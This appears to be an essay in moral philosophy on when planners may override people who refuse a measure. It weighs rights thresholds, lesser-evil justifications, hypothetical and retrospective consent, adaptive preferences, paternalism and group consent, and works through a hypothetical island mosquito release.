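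Suppose that the threshold for killing one innocent person is 1,000 lives. Then a government that can stop a bomb only by killing a hostage may do so to save 1,000 people but not 999. Alexander objects that such a number is arbitrary. One more person in danger hardly seems enough to make a terrible wrong permissible, and nothing in the idea of a right explains why the number should be 1,000 instead of 900 or 2,000.

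He also describes a puzzle about cases just below the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger, someone could drag one more person into danger and then be permitted to kill the hostage to save all 1,000. A defender of thresholds can answer that people who endanger others to reach the threshold may not count those others toward it. That seems right, though planners could still find reasons to describe more people as already at risk.

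One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the threshold is vague. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, saving two lives may clearly fail to justify a killing and saving a million may clearly justify it, even though no exact number marks the change. Vagueness explains why nobody can find the line, but not why the unclear cases lie around 1,000 rather than around 10.

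*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025), which is about how developed a being's capacities must be before the being matters morally, also rejects vagueness as an answer. It proposes instead that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference. A similar view might work for rights. Killing to save 999 people would then be only slightly wrong, and killing to save 1,000 would be only just permissible, and the victim's family would still be owed a great deal.

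*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd, argues against Alexander that thresholds belong within deontology. Below the threshold, the duty not to kill prevails because it is more stringent than the duty to save lives. Once the number of lives at stake passes the threshold, the duty to save them becomes more stringent and prevails instead. This explains why there is a threshold, but not where it lies.

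On a sliding scale, the weightier a right is, the larger the benefit needed to justify infringing it. Saving one life might justify breaking someone's window, but it might take saving ten to justify breaking their arm and 1,000 to justify killing them. These numbers are invented, but their order follows how much each right protects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that a sliding scale may collapse into a kind of consequentialism. A person who counted each killing she committed as equal to 1,000 deaths would reach the same verdict in the hostage case. This need not matter for the hostage's protection, which is the same under either description. But it is also unclear how to reason once the threshold has been passed. If killing one hostage saves 1,000 people and killing a second would save three more, simple consequentialist arithmetic favours the second killing, although saving three lives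 would not come close to justifying it on its own.

Alexander is right that nobody has derived the threshold. But giving up thresholds altogether is also a problem, because either no number of lives could justify even a trivial infringement, or rights would offer no protection whenever infringing them produced a better overall result. The more practical worry is that, without an established threshold, planners will choose one themselves, and they have a motive to choose a low one.

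### Permission or duty

People who override others often claim that they had no choice. When infringing someone's rights prevents enough harm to be justified, philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. Most who believe in rights think it only permits the act. Helen Frowe argues that it almost always requires it. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) set out her argument in three premises:

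1. We must minimise harm to others when we can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. Turning the trolley minimises harm without violating anyone's rights.
3. Turning the trolley does not impose an unreasonable cost on the bystander.

If all three premises are true, the bystander must turn the trolley. Some philosophers reject the second premise, including Thomson, who changed her mind in 2008 and argued that turning the trolley is wrong. Others reject the third, because becoming a killer is a heavy burden to force on anyone.

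Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reject the first. They compare the bystander to someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy. A slightly higher salary in law would not settle her choice, because her reasons for each career are only roughly balanced. It would settle a choice between two otherwise identical law firms. In the same way, the reasons against killing the workman might roughly balance the reasons for saving five people, and also the reasons for saving six. The bystander may then either kill the workman or let the others die.

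In their example, if saving three lives is enough to permit turning the trolley, it might take saving more than 15 to make turning it required. If saving 100 lives is enough to permit pushing someone in front of the trolley, it might take saving more than 500 to make pushing them required. In this model, a weightier right raises both numbers and widens the gap between them.

The dispute matters to anyone who claims a duty to override a refusal. If Gordon-Solmon and Pummer are right, there is a range in which a plan would save enough people to permit overriding a refusal but not enough to require it. Within that range, a planner who respects the refusal does nothing wrong, and one who chooses to go ahead owes the objectors reasons. If Frowe is right, a planner who has a lesser-evil justification and holds back has usually failed the people she could have saved. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim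 only that their view is no less plausible than Frowe's, which is fair because they rely mainly on the intuition that one extra life would not settle the matter. They also agree with her that saving enough people makes the act obligatory. The disagreement therefore matters least for plans that promise the largest benefits, where it is more pressing to ask whether the promise is reliable.

In the debate over the death penalty, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* calls the evidence for deterrence highly suspect and argues that even proof would not create this duty. An execution is a purposeful killing by the state, unlike a murder the state fails to deter. Someone can accept that some catastrophe could justify killing an innocent person without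 accepting executions whenever they would save more lives than they take.

### One violation to prevent five

In the mob case, the official who refuses to frame an innocent man allows more people to suffer the same kind of wrong. This problem is called the paradox of deontology. If violations of rights are so bad, why not commit one to prevent five?

The usual reply is that rights govern each person's own conduct, so I have a duty not to kill rather than a duty to minimise killings by anyone. Critics find this self-absorbed, as if my avoiding wrongdoing mattered more than five people's lives. A case from Thomson helps to answer them. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them for their money, and he now regrets it. He will have murdered five people if he lets them die, but killed only one if he takes the young man's organs to save them. A surgeon concerned with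 his own record would operate, yet it still seems plain that he must not. The constraint therefore seems to come from the young man's claim against the surgeon rather than from the surgeon's record.

Some philosophers deny that five wrongs are worse than one, because no single person suffers all five. This view closely follows Nozick's idea about separate persons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if five deaths are no worse than one, saving four more people is no reason to turn the trolley away from the five. Nor would four more deaths be a reason against turning a trolley from one person onto five. Most rights theorists won't accept that, and they are still looking for a way to take the number of people saved into account without also justifying killing the young man.

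Frances Kamm argues that the paradox overlooks people's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, then everyone, including the five, would have the status of someone others may sacrifice. A constraint against such killing gives all six a higher status, even when it leads to more deaths. But people also gain a kind of status if others may do more to save them, and it isn't obvious why protection from being sacrificed should matter more.

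### What the victim has reason to care about

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, objects that these distinctions may not matter to the people they are supposed to protect. He imagines that Maria can save either herself or a man called Wilfred, but not both. She may save herself if that means letting Wilfred die, but if she would have to run him over, she must let herself die. Wilfred doesn't want to die, but he wouldn't give up anything to be left to die rather than killed. Carlsmith asks why Maria should have to die for this difference if Wilfred has no reason to care about it.

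He raises the same worry about the difference between being pushed in front of a trolley and having one turned on you, and about the difference between intended and foreseen harm. The paradox of deontology also becomes worse if rights exist to protect interests. The five potential victims have the same interests as the one, so it is strange that theirs don't prevail.

One could reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged. Carlsmith anticipates this reply and calls it circular, because Maria wrongs Wilfred by killing him only if the distinction already matters. Carlsmith leaves room for a practical defence, that people live together better under a strong rule against killing. That defence may well succeed, but it relies again on rule consequentialism.

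Carlsmith's objection is weaker against rights to refuse than against the distinction between killing and letting die. Mary Schloendorff, whose surgeons removed a tumour after she had forbidden an operation, cared who made the decision, and she had reason to care apart from the effect on her health. Carlsmith accepts that a constraint could be justified if Wilfred had a stronger interest in not being killed than in not being left to die. Many objectors do have an interest of this kind. Someone who would rather face a larger natural danger than a smaller one imposed by her neighbours is not mistaken about what she wants, though it remains open how many other people's lives her preference can outweigh.

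### The two versions of the island

The release of mosquitoes on the invented island does not use the objectors as a means, because the scientists could still end the disease if all the objectors left. But it creates a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one, so it resembles the lethal fumes in Hospital more than the trolley. Nozick's complaint that one person bears a burden for another's benefit applies fully in version B but only weakly in version A, where the release makes the objectors safer too. In version A, their main complaint is that someone else has taken control of a risk to their lives.

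To apply a threshold, suppose that a chance of killing someone counts in proportion to its size, though many rights theorists would dispute this. Suppose also that only benefits to the other 7,000 residents can justify the release, because the objectors have turned down their own share.

| Over ten years | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths of objectors that the release causes | 0.6 | 2 |
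| Expected lives saved among other residents | 65.1 | 95 |
| Lives saved for each expected death of an objector | About 109 | About 48 |

With a threshold of three lives saved for each person killed, the release is permissible in both versions. With a threshold of 100 it is permissible only in version A, and with a threshold of 1,000 it is wrong in both. Three is probably too low, because most people would not make the gas in Hospital to save five. The figure of 1,000 may be too high, because it came from a case of deliberately killing a hostage. With a threshold between these, the release is easier to justify in version A than in version B, a difference that counting lives alone would not show. In either version, the scientists would owe treatment and compensation to anyone the insects harmed, and an explanation to everyone who had refused.

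The verdict also depends on how far ahead the scientists count. In version B, a threshold of 1,000 would require the release to save 2,000 other residents. The release is expected to save 9.5 a year, so it would take about 210 years to reach that number if it caused no deaths after the first decade. A team that counts that far ahead could therefore claim to have passed even a very high threshold. A threshold gives people who refuse now little protection from such planners unless there is some limit on how much distant and uncertain beneficiaries can count against them.

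## Consent that people would have given, or may give later

People who go ahead despite a refusal often deny that they need to meet a standard as demanding as a threshold. They claim that the objectors would agree if they understood the plan, or will be grateful once it has worked. If such agreement or gratitude counted as consent, going ahead would not infringe anyone's rights, because consent waives them.

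### Three people who have not consented

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts with three cases in which it seems natural to appeal to hypothetical consent. An unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion, and the doctors reason that she would have agreed to one if she had been awake. A state claims authority over citizens who never accepted it, on the grounds that they would have if they had been rational. A passer-by holds back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. They share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, but the man would surely have agreed to be stopped if he had known the bridge was unsafe.

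One objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent, even of a weaker kind. Consent is a power that changes what others may do only if the person uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to water that would have been there in other circumstances, which doesn't help someone who is thirsty now.

The second objection is that the reasons behind the imagined consent do all the work. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about people and projects she would otherwise lose. Those already seem to be good reasons to give her the blood, whether or not anyone imagines her agreeing. Enoch puts this as a "Transitivity Argument", which in the patient's case runs:

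1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

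Enoch grants the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He points out that several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, the best explanation of that effect may be that the substance is soluble. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these is true, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

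This reply works best when the imagined change is small, like waking the patient or telling the man about the bridge. Enoch suspects it works less well for the citizens who would have agreed "if they had been rational". To find out what a rational citizen would accept, we have to examine the reasons for accepting it, and those reasons then seem to justify the state directly. Planners who claim that any reasonable person would agree are likewise restating the case for their plan, and the objectors' imagined agreement adds nothing to it.

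### Deep commitments and the final say

Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids her to accept a transfusion. She would benefit from the blood as much as the first patient would, and neither can speak, yet treating her seems more troubling. Enoch then adds a patient who would refuse only because he is anxious about needles. He may want to be rid of his anxiety, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it. Enoch considers overriding a commitment so central to a person an assault on her self.

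He concludes that consent protects two values that often go together. Non-alienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say. In his example of a case where only sovereignty is at stake, a daughter worries about her father's health and won't pass him the salt. The salt doesn't bear on any of the father's deep commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect a decision that belongs to him.

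| Patient who needs blood | Has the patient refused? | Would giving the blood go against a deep commitment? | Value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | No | No | Neither |
| Unconscious, anxious about needles | No | No | Neither, or very little |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes | Non-alienation |
| Conscious, anxious about needles | Yes | No | Sovereignty |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes | Both |

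Enoch is more confident about how these cases differ than about what the doctors should do in each. He thinks they may treat the first two patients but is unsure about the others.

Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. A person's deep commitments remain while she is unconscious, so others can still act in keeping with them. But if the father has decided to have the salt, it makes no difference to his sovereignty that he would have decided otherwise in better circumstances.

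A critic might reply that deep commitments alone now explain the difference between cases, so hypothetical consent is again superfluous. To test this, Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is sincere but weak-willed, and who would have given in and asked for the blood if he had been awake. His deep commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch finds the case unclear, but tentatively thinks it differs from the case of a steadfast believer and from the case of someone with no religious objection, which would mean that both deep commitments and hypothetical consent matter.

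Enoch thinks sovereignty matters a great deal in politics. A ruler who governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives nobody a say is still a dictator. Enoch calls it "ludicrous" to tell someone that coercing her is no threat to her liberty because her own deeper commitments support the policy.

### When a competent person has said no

Hypothetical consent is most useful when the person affected cannot be asked. According to *Defensive Harm Consent and Intervention*, a rescuer may defend a sleeping victim from attack, since the victim cannot consent, but may not defend a victim who validly refuses. Once a competent person has refused, others have no reason to guess what that person would say.

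That doesn't make every refusal decisive. Enoch's account shows that overriding a competent person offends against her sovereignty, but not how many lives would outweigh that offense. Since there is an offense to outweigh, scientists who override the islanders still need to justify infringing their rights.

The man at the bridge is not an exception, even though he resists. He doesn't know that the bridge might collapse, so he has not refused to be saved from that danger. The passer-by also holds him only until the interpreter comes, and then leaves the decision to him. If the man hears the warning and still wants to cross, the passer-by can no longer claim that he would agree to be held if he knew of the danger.

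Unlike the passer-by, the scientists on the island can explain and then ask again. Suppose that 1,800 of the 3,000 objectors refuse because they think the released mosquitoes bite, and that a clear explanation wins over 1,500 of them. The scientists then have actual consent from those 1,500 and no longer need hypothetical consent. If the other 1,500 objectors have understood and still refuse, it is false that they would agree if they understood.

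Planners can always claim that people who still object haven't understood. One safeguard is to settle beforehand what counts as understanding, such as being able to describe the 5% chance of failure and what would happen then. If the objectors can do this as well as the supporters, ignorance doesn't explain why they refuse.

Correctly predicting that someone would consent doesn't always make it acceptable to act without asking. Enoch uses Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. An islander could feel the same way about the air around her house.

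### What people could accept

Two well-known tests depend on what people could accept, whatever they would actually say. Derek Parfit developed one of them from Kant's idea that it is wrong to treat people in ways they cannot possibly consent to. Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill take Kant's idea to mean that we must give people the chance to agree or refuse. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) distinguishes two readings of the idea and argues that it does not make all coercion wrong, because people can rationally consent to being coerced. Most of us, for example, would vote for a law that forces everyone, including ourselves, to pay taxes.

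Giving everyone a veto would not work on the island, because residents at risk from the disease could veto leaving things as they are. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) quotes Parfit's Consent Principle from his book *On What Matters*. The principle forbids treating someone in a way that she would lack sufficient reasons to agree to, but it gives nobody a veto. A person can have sufficient reasons both to consent and to refuse, in which case either answer would be rational. In *What we could rationally will* (2004), Parfit ties these reasons to what is worth caring about, rather than to a person's own desires or self-interest.

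In version B of the island case, an objector gains nothing from the release and takes on a 1 in 1,500 risk of death. But the release is expected to save 95 of her neighbours, and on Parfit's view saving them also gives her reasons to consent. These reasons are probably sufficient, so the principle does not rule out the release. It may even rule out holding the release back. In that case, a resident who lives with the disease would face a 1 in 70 risk of death instead of 1 in 1,400 so that 3,000 other people could avoid two expected deaths between them, and it isn't clear that she has sufficient reason to consent to that. This may illustrate a worry in *Parfit Humanity and Consent III* (2011) that the principle is too demanding.

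The same commentary notes that, on Parfit's view, people can rationally consent to wrong acts. Planners who show that the objectors could rationally consent to a plan have therefore passed one test, but they have not shown that the plan is right. The principle also faces a version of the objection that Enoch answers. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* reports the complaint that an act is wrong because of whatever gives people reason to reject it, and that their inability to consent rationally adds nothing to this explanation.

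A defender of the objectors could ask the harder question of whether they could rationally consent to a release that overrides their own refusal. This question at least takes the refusal into account. But someone who can rationally accept forced taxation may also be able to accept such a release, especially if her refusal might lead to many deaths.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only to what a principle would mean for an individual, so 95 people can't add their complaints together. In version B, the objector can complain of an extra 1 in 1,500 risk of death. If a principle forbade the release, a resident who lives with the disease could complain of losing a reduction in risk of about 1 in 74 (1/70 − 1/1,400). Her complaint is about 20 times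 as large, so on these figures the objector can't reasonably reject a principle that permits the release. This compares people's prospects, but contractualists disagree about whether to compare those or what eventually happens to people.

The two tests can give different answers even when the same number of lives is at stake. Suppose that the disease threatens 70 million people on a mainland instead of 7,000 people on the island, and still kills 100 of them in ten years. The release is still expected to save 95 lives, so the result of Parfit's test is unchanged. But the release now reduces each mainlander's risk by only about 1 in 737,000. The objector's complaint is nearly 500 times as large as any of theirs, so Scanlon's test supports her.

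Alternatives also matter in Scanlon's test. Suppose the scientists could halve the deaths from a failed release by stocking the island's clinics with a cheap drug. An objector could then reasonably reject a principle that let them release the mosquitoes without supplying the drug, even if she had to accept one that required it. A release without the drug can also fail Parfit's test, but Scanlon's makes such alternatives easier to notice because it always compares one principle with another.

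Scanlon's test protects objectors better than Parfit's, because many small benefits can't be added together to outweigh a serious complaint. But both tests can allow a plan to go ahead despite an objector's refusal. So can David Estlund's requirement that political power be acceptable to all qualified points of view, because it doesn't count every actual refusal. Passing such a test may show that planners can justify the release to the objectors, but it doesn't give the objectors the final decision.

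### "They will thank us later"

Approval given after the act comes too late to be consent. A patient who is later glad that a surgeon ignored her refusal may forgive him and decide not to sue. Both responses make sense only if he wronged her or owed her something. Her gladness might still be evidence that the operation was a good idea.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when expecting to be glad about a choice is reliable evidence that you should make it. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film, and she knew she would be glad the next day if she worked. That seems a good reason to think she should work. But a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can also predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, and it doesn't follow that she should have it now. If she waits, she will probably love a different child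 and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning would support both choices.

The reasoning seems to depend on a principle Harman calls "Reflection for Desires". On this principle, if I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, I should have that preference now. Harman argues that the principle is false, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love. A young mother can reasonably prefer the life in which her child exists, even if she admits that waiting would have been better. Before the child exists, she doesn't have the love that makes this preference reasonable.

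Twenty years after a government builds a dam that floods a valley, the villagers it moved may have partners they met in the new town, and children who would not otherwise exist. They can sincerely and reasonably be glad that things went as they did. But if the government had left the valley alone, they would have had different children and been glad of that instead, so their gladness doesn't show that the dam was justified.

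Measuring how grateful people are doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but she would be gladder to have that child than she would be to have stopped at four, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

Harman thinks later gladness can still be evidence. In the case of the paper, the person will be glad she worked because working is the better choice. Reasoning from later gladness fails when something else explains the gladness, such as misleading evidence, attachment to a particular person, or someone's inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become. A similar problem arises when people rely on the testimony of others who have already made a choice. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses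 the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad that their own children exist.

On the island, people who once objected might approve of the release after ten years in which nobody died of the disease or the mosquitoes. Their approval would reflect information they didn't have when they refused. It would be good evidence that the release had turned out well, but weaker evidence that the scientists were right to take the risk. People would be just as thankful for a reckless release that had a 50% chance of disaster but happened to succeed. If it had failed, the people it killed could not have expressed their disapproval.

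Predicting this gratitude before the release adds nothing to the scientists' case. If the islanders will be grateful only if the release works, the scientists can be 95% confident of gratitude only because they are 95% confident of success. An objector who doubts that the release will work has the same reason to doubt that the islanders will be grateful.

### Approval that the imposition produces

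People sometimes come to support a measure once it is in force. They may have learned something, or they may simply have got used to it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses the second possibility as a case of adaptive preferences. In the standard example, because a fox can't reach some grapes, he persuades himself that he doesn't want them, even though they are no less sweet.

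Someone can settle for second best without forming an adaptive preference. In another of Enoch's examples, a teenager who would most like to be a great composer finds that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy over law. She may always have preferred philosophy to law, so her preference needn't have changed. Her preference would be adaptive if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even with the talent to be a great composer.

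Nobody can take back the released mosquitoes, so an islander who says in a survey that she now wants to live with them peacefully may only be choosing the best option she has left. Enoch points out that someone who picks the best of several bad options consents to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. Surveyors would have to ask her whether she would still choose no release if she could.

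Another islander might find her resentment so painful that she persuades herself she never minded. Enoch sees something irrational in this, because she changed her mind to feel better, not because she learned anything about the release, but he doesn't think that is enough to make her preference non-autonomous. In his view, a preference lacks the value of autonomy, in the sense of non-alienation, if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the relevant way. His main example is a woman in a highly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Even if she fully endorses this, Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes.

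An injustice in a preference's history does not by itself stop the preference from being the person's own. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim comes to love playing it, that love can still be the victim's own. People can also make a preference their own later, perhaps by recognising what shaped it and endorsing it anyway.

Enoch holds that an injustice can undermine the autonomy of a preference even if other considerations outweigh the injustice and justify the act. This is a reply to planners who may object that the argument assumes their imposition was unjust, which they deny. Even if the scientists were justified in overriding the islanders, they couldn't defend themselves by pointing to approval they had produced by wearing people down. They could point to approval that came from seeing the disease disappear, because the same evidence would have persuaded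 people who had agreed to the release from the start.

The account can also be used against objectors. Suppose the islanders refuse because they distrust doctors, after colonial doctors experimented on their grandparents. Planners could argue that the refusal isn't really the islanders' own because injustice produced it. Enoch accepts that non-alienation gives no reason to protect a choice to the extent that injustice shaped it in this way. He calls this conclusion "dangerous" and adds that it is not itself a reason to interfere, that sovereignty still matters, and that outsiders will often struggle to tell which choices are affected.

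The islanders' distrust is partly a sensible conclusion from how doctors behaved, and people shouldn't lose protection for their choices because they learned something from being wronged. Enoch's account avoids that result only if learning from an injustice doesn't count as having one's preferences shaped by it "in the appropriate way". He admits he hasn't made that phrase fully clear, so planners should be slow to use his account to dismiss a refusal.

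## Overriding people for their own good

Planners who can't claim that the objectors have agreed, or would agree, may still say they are acting for the objectors' own good. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill rejected this as a reason for coercion. Under his harm principle, society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop, but not force him.

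Mill had other reasons for opposing interference with people for their own good, besides his fear that the public would judge by its own tastes. A person usually cares more about his own welfare than other people do, and he knows far more about his feelings and circumstances. Making choices also develops his judgement, much as exercise develops a muscle. But Mill did not extend this protection to children or to whole peoples he considered too "backward" to improve through discussion. He thought a despot could legitimately rule such peoples for their own improvement, which shows how broad an exception for people who supposedly can't judge for themselves may become.

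Mill's reasons depend largely on what happens when people are left free. They would be much weaker if people often chose badly by their own standards and a government could reliably correct their choices.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism stops people from making uninformed or involuntary choices, while hard paternalism stops even informed, voluntary ones. Mill accepted some soft paternalism. The example of the man at the unsafe bridge comes from Mill, who thought that stopping the man does not really infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there was only a risk of falling, Mill thought a warning was enough.

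Joel Feinberg defended a similar limit in *Harm to Self* (1986). He compared a person's authority over her own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory, which even a trivial incursion violates. Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2003) explains that, for Feinberg, a person's choices and her good usually coincide, but when they conflict, a truly voluntary choice always takes priority. A choice made in ignorance lacks this protection because it may not express what she wants.

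Two years later, Feinberg conceded that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for interfering with her, though rarely, if ever, a strong enough one. Pope goes further and allows hard paternalism under seven conditions. There must be strong evidence that the interference will probably succeed, will prevent significant harm, will do less harm than it prevents, and is no more restrictive than necessary. There must also be no available alternative that is both morally better and less restrictive, and the person's interest in the freedom she loses must be either slight or irrational. Most of these conditions would apply to any sensible policy. The last is the most contentious, since it lets someone else decide whether what matters to her is rational.

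Soft paternalism can also justify overriding almost anyone if knowing the facts isn't enough to count as informed. For example, many motorcyclists who ride without helmets know the risk, so people who want to stop them sometimes say that they don't "appreciate" it.

### Conly's case for coercion

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, uses the same difficulty to argue for more coercion. She thinks nobody can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices, or between making cigarettes unaffordable and banning them, so governments should ask only whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs. Her argument has four steps:

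1. We value people's freedom to run their own lives because we think they are good at deciding how to reach their goals.
2. Psychologists and behavioural economists have shown that people often choose badly, and that information doesn't always cure this.
3. Respecting someone's worth does not require letting her do herself serious harm through an error in thinking.
4. So a government may force people to do what serves their own goals, when the benefits exceed the costs.

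Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Anyone would grab his arm, even if he refused to believe the warning. She considers smoking a similar mistake, since most smokers probably wish they had never started. About 20% of American adults smoked when she wrote, despite health campaigns and high prices. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions, require people to save more and restrict their debts. She rejects "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, partly because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly.

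The second step is fairly convincing, but the first is doubtful. A person can value making a decision herself even if she makes it badly. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) describes a son who takes away his dieting father's dessert, which serves the father's deep commitments but denies him the final say. Evidence that people reason badly doesn't show that the final say is worthless, so Conly needs a moral argument that it matters less than the harm people do to themselves.

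One objection to paternalism is that people differ in what they want. Mill feared that paternalistic laws would make everyone alike. Conly replies that people tend to conform even without such laws, and that government can counteract conformity, for example by requiring schools to teach children things their community doesn't want them to learn. She also thinks Mill overestimated how readily unhappy people change their ways.

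This doesn't fully answer the objection. Jonathan Parry, in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes Tony, a nutrition expert who knows his diet will kill him early and prefers a short life full of chocolate. Sally buys all the chocolate in town to stop him. Conly says that paternalists should serve people's own values, but that people's choices don't always reveal those values, especially about unhealthy food. That may be true of many people who overeat, but Tony's choice does reflect his values, so Sally isn't correcting a mistake.

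Critics also find coercive paternalism insulting. Conly answers that judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful, and that coercive paternalism singles nobody out, because everyone makes these errors in reasoning. This is a good defence of a general law, but it doesn't help planners who say that the people refusing their plan are irrational. If everyone reasons badly, the people who agreed to the plan may have reasoned badly too.

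The third objection is that officials will abuse the power. Conly replies that any system of law can be misused, and that she wants elected governments to do the coercing, not individuals correcting one another. Officials have the same biases as everyone else, but she thinks they judge better when they aren't the ones being tempted. She would usually rather stop companies from making cigarettes than punish smokers, and she counts people's resentment as a drawback of coercion. She would leave marriages and careers alone because nobody can predict well enough how they will turn out, and notes that J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips. These limits make her proposal less alarming, but officials who aren't tempted by cigarettes may still be tempted by money, votes or a favourite project.

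### When a measure cannot be given to some and withheld from others

A ban on cigarettes would apply to smokers who want help quitting and to smokers who don't. Fluoridated water is an even clearer case, because a town can't easily fluoridate one house's supply but not the next. Most residents may want fluoride for their teeth while a minority refuses it.

In the 1980s Feinberg, Richard Arneson and Gerald Dworkin all argued that a policy that restricts everyone's options is not paternalistic if it is for the sake of the majority who want it. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, objects that they say too little about the minority, whose options the policy still restricts against their will. On their view, a society whose majority was obsessed with its own health could impose a strict regime on everybody without counting as paternalistic. Grill also thinks the policymaker's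 motive matters less than what each group is due.

Grill then asks when a divided group can be treated as if it had consented. Simply counting members gives the wrong answer because some agree only for the sake of others. Suppose a town will ban gambling if at least 70% of its members want the ban for their own sake. Twenty addicts want it for themselves, two people who rarely gamble want it for the addicts' good, and two keen gamblers oppose it, so the ban passes (20/24 = 83%). If five more people who rarely gamble arrive and support the ban for others' sake, it fails (20/29 = 69%). If four more keen gamblers arrive instead and oppose it, it passes (20/28 = 71%). It makes little sense for five supporters to defeat the ban when four opponents would not. He therefore considers comparing only those who agree for their own sake with those who refuse for their own sake.

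Even that comparison leaves out how much people have at stake. In another of Grill's examples, 81% of a group of Spartan warriors mildly approve of a ban on lounging in the courtyard, but the other 19% can't endure their training without their afternoons together there. In Athens, 81% of the warriors desperately want a courtyard, and the 19% who object would only have to walk slightly farther. Grill thinks only the Athenians could plausibly be treated as having consented.

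But if a rule counts every gain and loss to every member, it becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a benefit to someone who refuses can help to justify overriding her. Grill leaves open which rule is best, and suggests that it may be more sensible to stop using group consent as a justification. That seems right, because a resident who consents waives only her own claim, not her neighbour's. Grill's rules measure how strong the case is for imposing the policy on people who have not consented.

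Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, adds that the same policy can be paternalistic towards one person and not another, because it may benefit only one of them, or only one of them may object. Removing the sleeping pills from a shared home to protect a suicidal resident may be paternalistic towards him, but it isn't paternalistic towards his housemate, who sometimes needs a pill to sleep and gets no benefit from losing them. A law against unsafe chainsaws can be paternalistic towards libertarian customers who oppose it, but not towards customers who welcome the protection.

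Grill also applies the term "paternalistic" to reasons for interfering, rather than to acts. On this view, a council that fluoridates water acts on a paternalistic reason when it counts the dental benefit to residents who refuse fluoride. If it counts only the benefit to residents who want fluoride, it is imposing something on some people for the sake of others. That isn't paternalism, but it still needs a justification, and proving that fluoride is good for the people who refuse it doesn't provide one. The council has to show that the benefit to the people who want fluoride is large enough to justify imposing it on those who refuse, and that the people who want it could not get nearly the same benefit in another way. The philosopher J. D. Trout replies that fluoridation is cheaper and more effective than handing out pills. If so, that supports fluoridation, but how strongly depends on how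 large the difference is.

### A rescue that some people refuse

Parry's work on defending people from attack helps explain why a benefit to someone who refuses it shouldn't count. In one of his cases, Bob will die without a medicine that comes as a gas, but he refuses it because his religion forbids it. A doctor who pumps the gas into his room wrongs him. In a second case, Bob doesn't need the medicine but can't move from his hospital bed. Dave, in the next bed, will develop a lifelong debilitating condition unless the doctor fills the ward with the gas at once. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to do so, even though Bob will breathe the gas against his will and the benefit to Dave is smaller than saving Bob's life would have been in the first case.

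He explains the difference with what he calls the "Power of Prudential Exclusion". Just as I can forbid others to use my property, I can forbid them to use my own good to justify their actions. Once Bob refuses, the doctor can no longer count the benefit to Bob as a reason, but can still count the benefit to Dave.

In *Intervention and Consent*, Parry (2025) imagines a kidnapper torturing five members of a religious group. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the kidnapper. One captive wants to be rescued, but the other four refuse because they are committed to nonviolence. Most people think the rescuer may shoot, so a majority of the victims can't veto the rescue of the fifth. Some philosophers conclude that refusals hardly matter in groups, since somebody will nearly always want to be saved.

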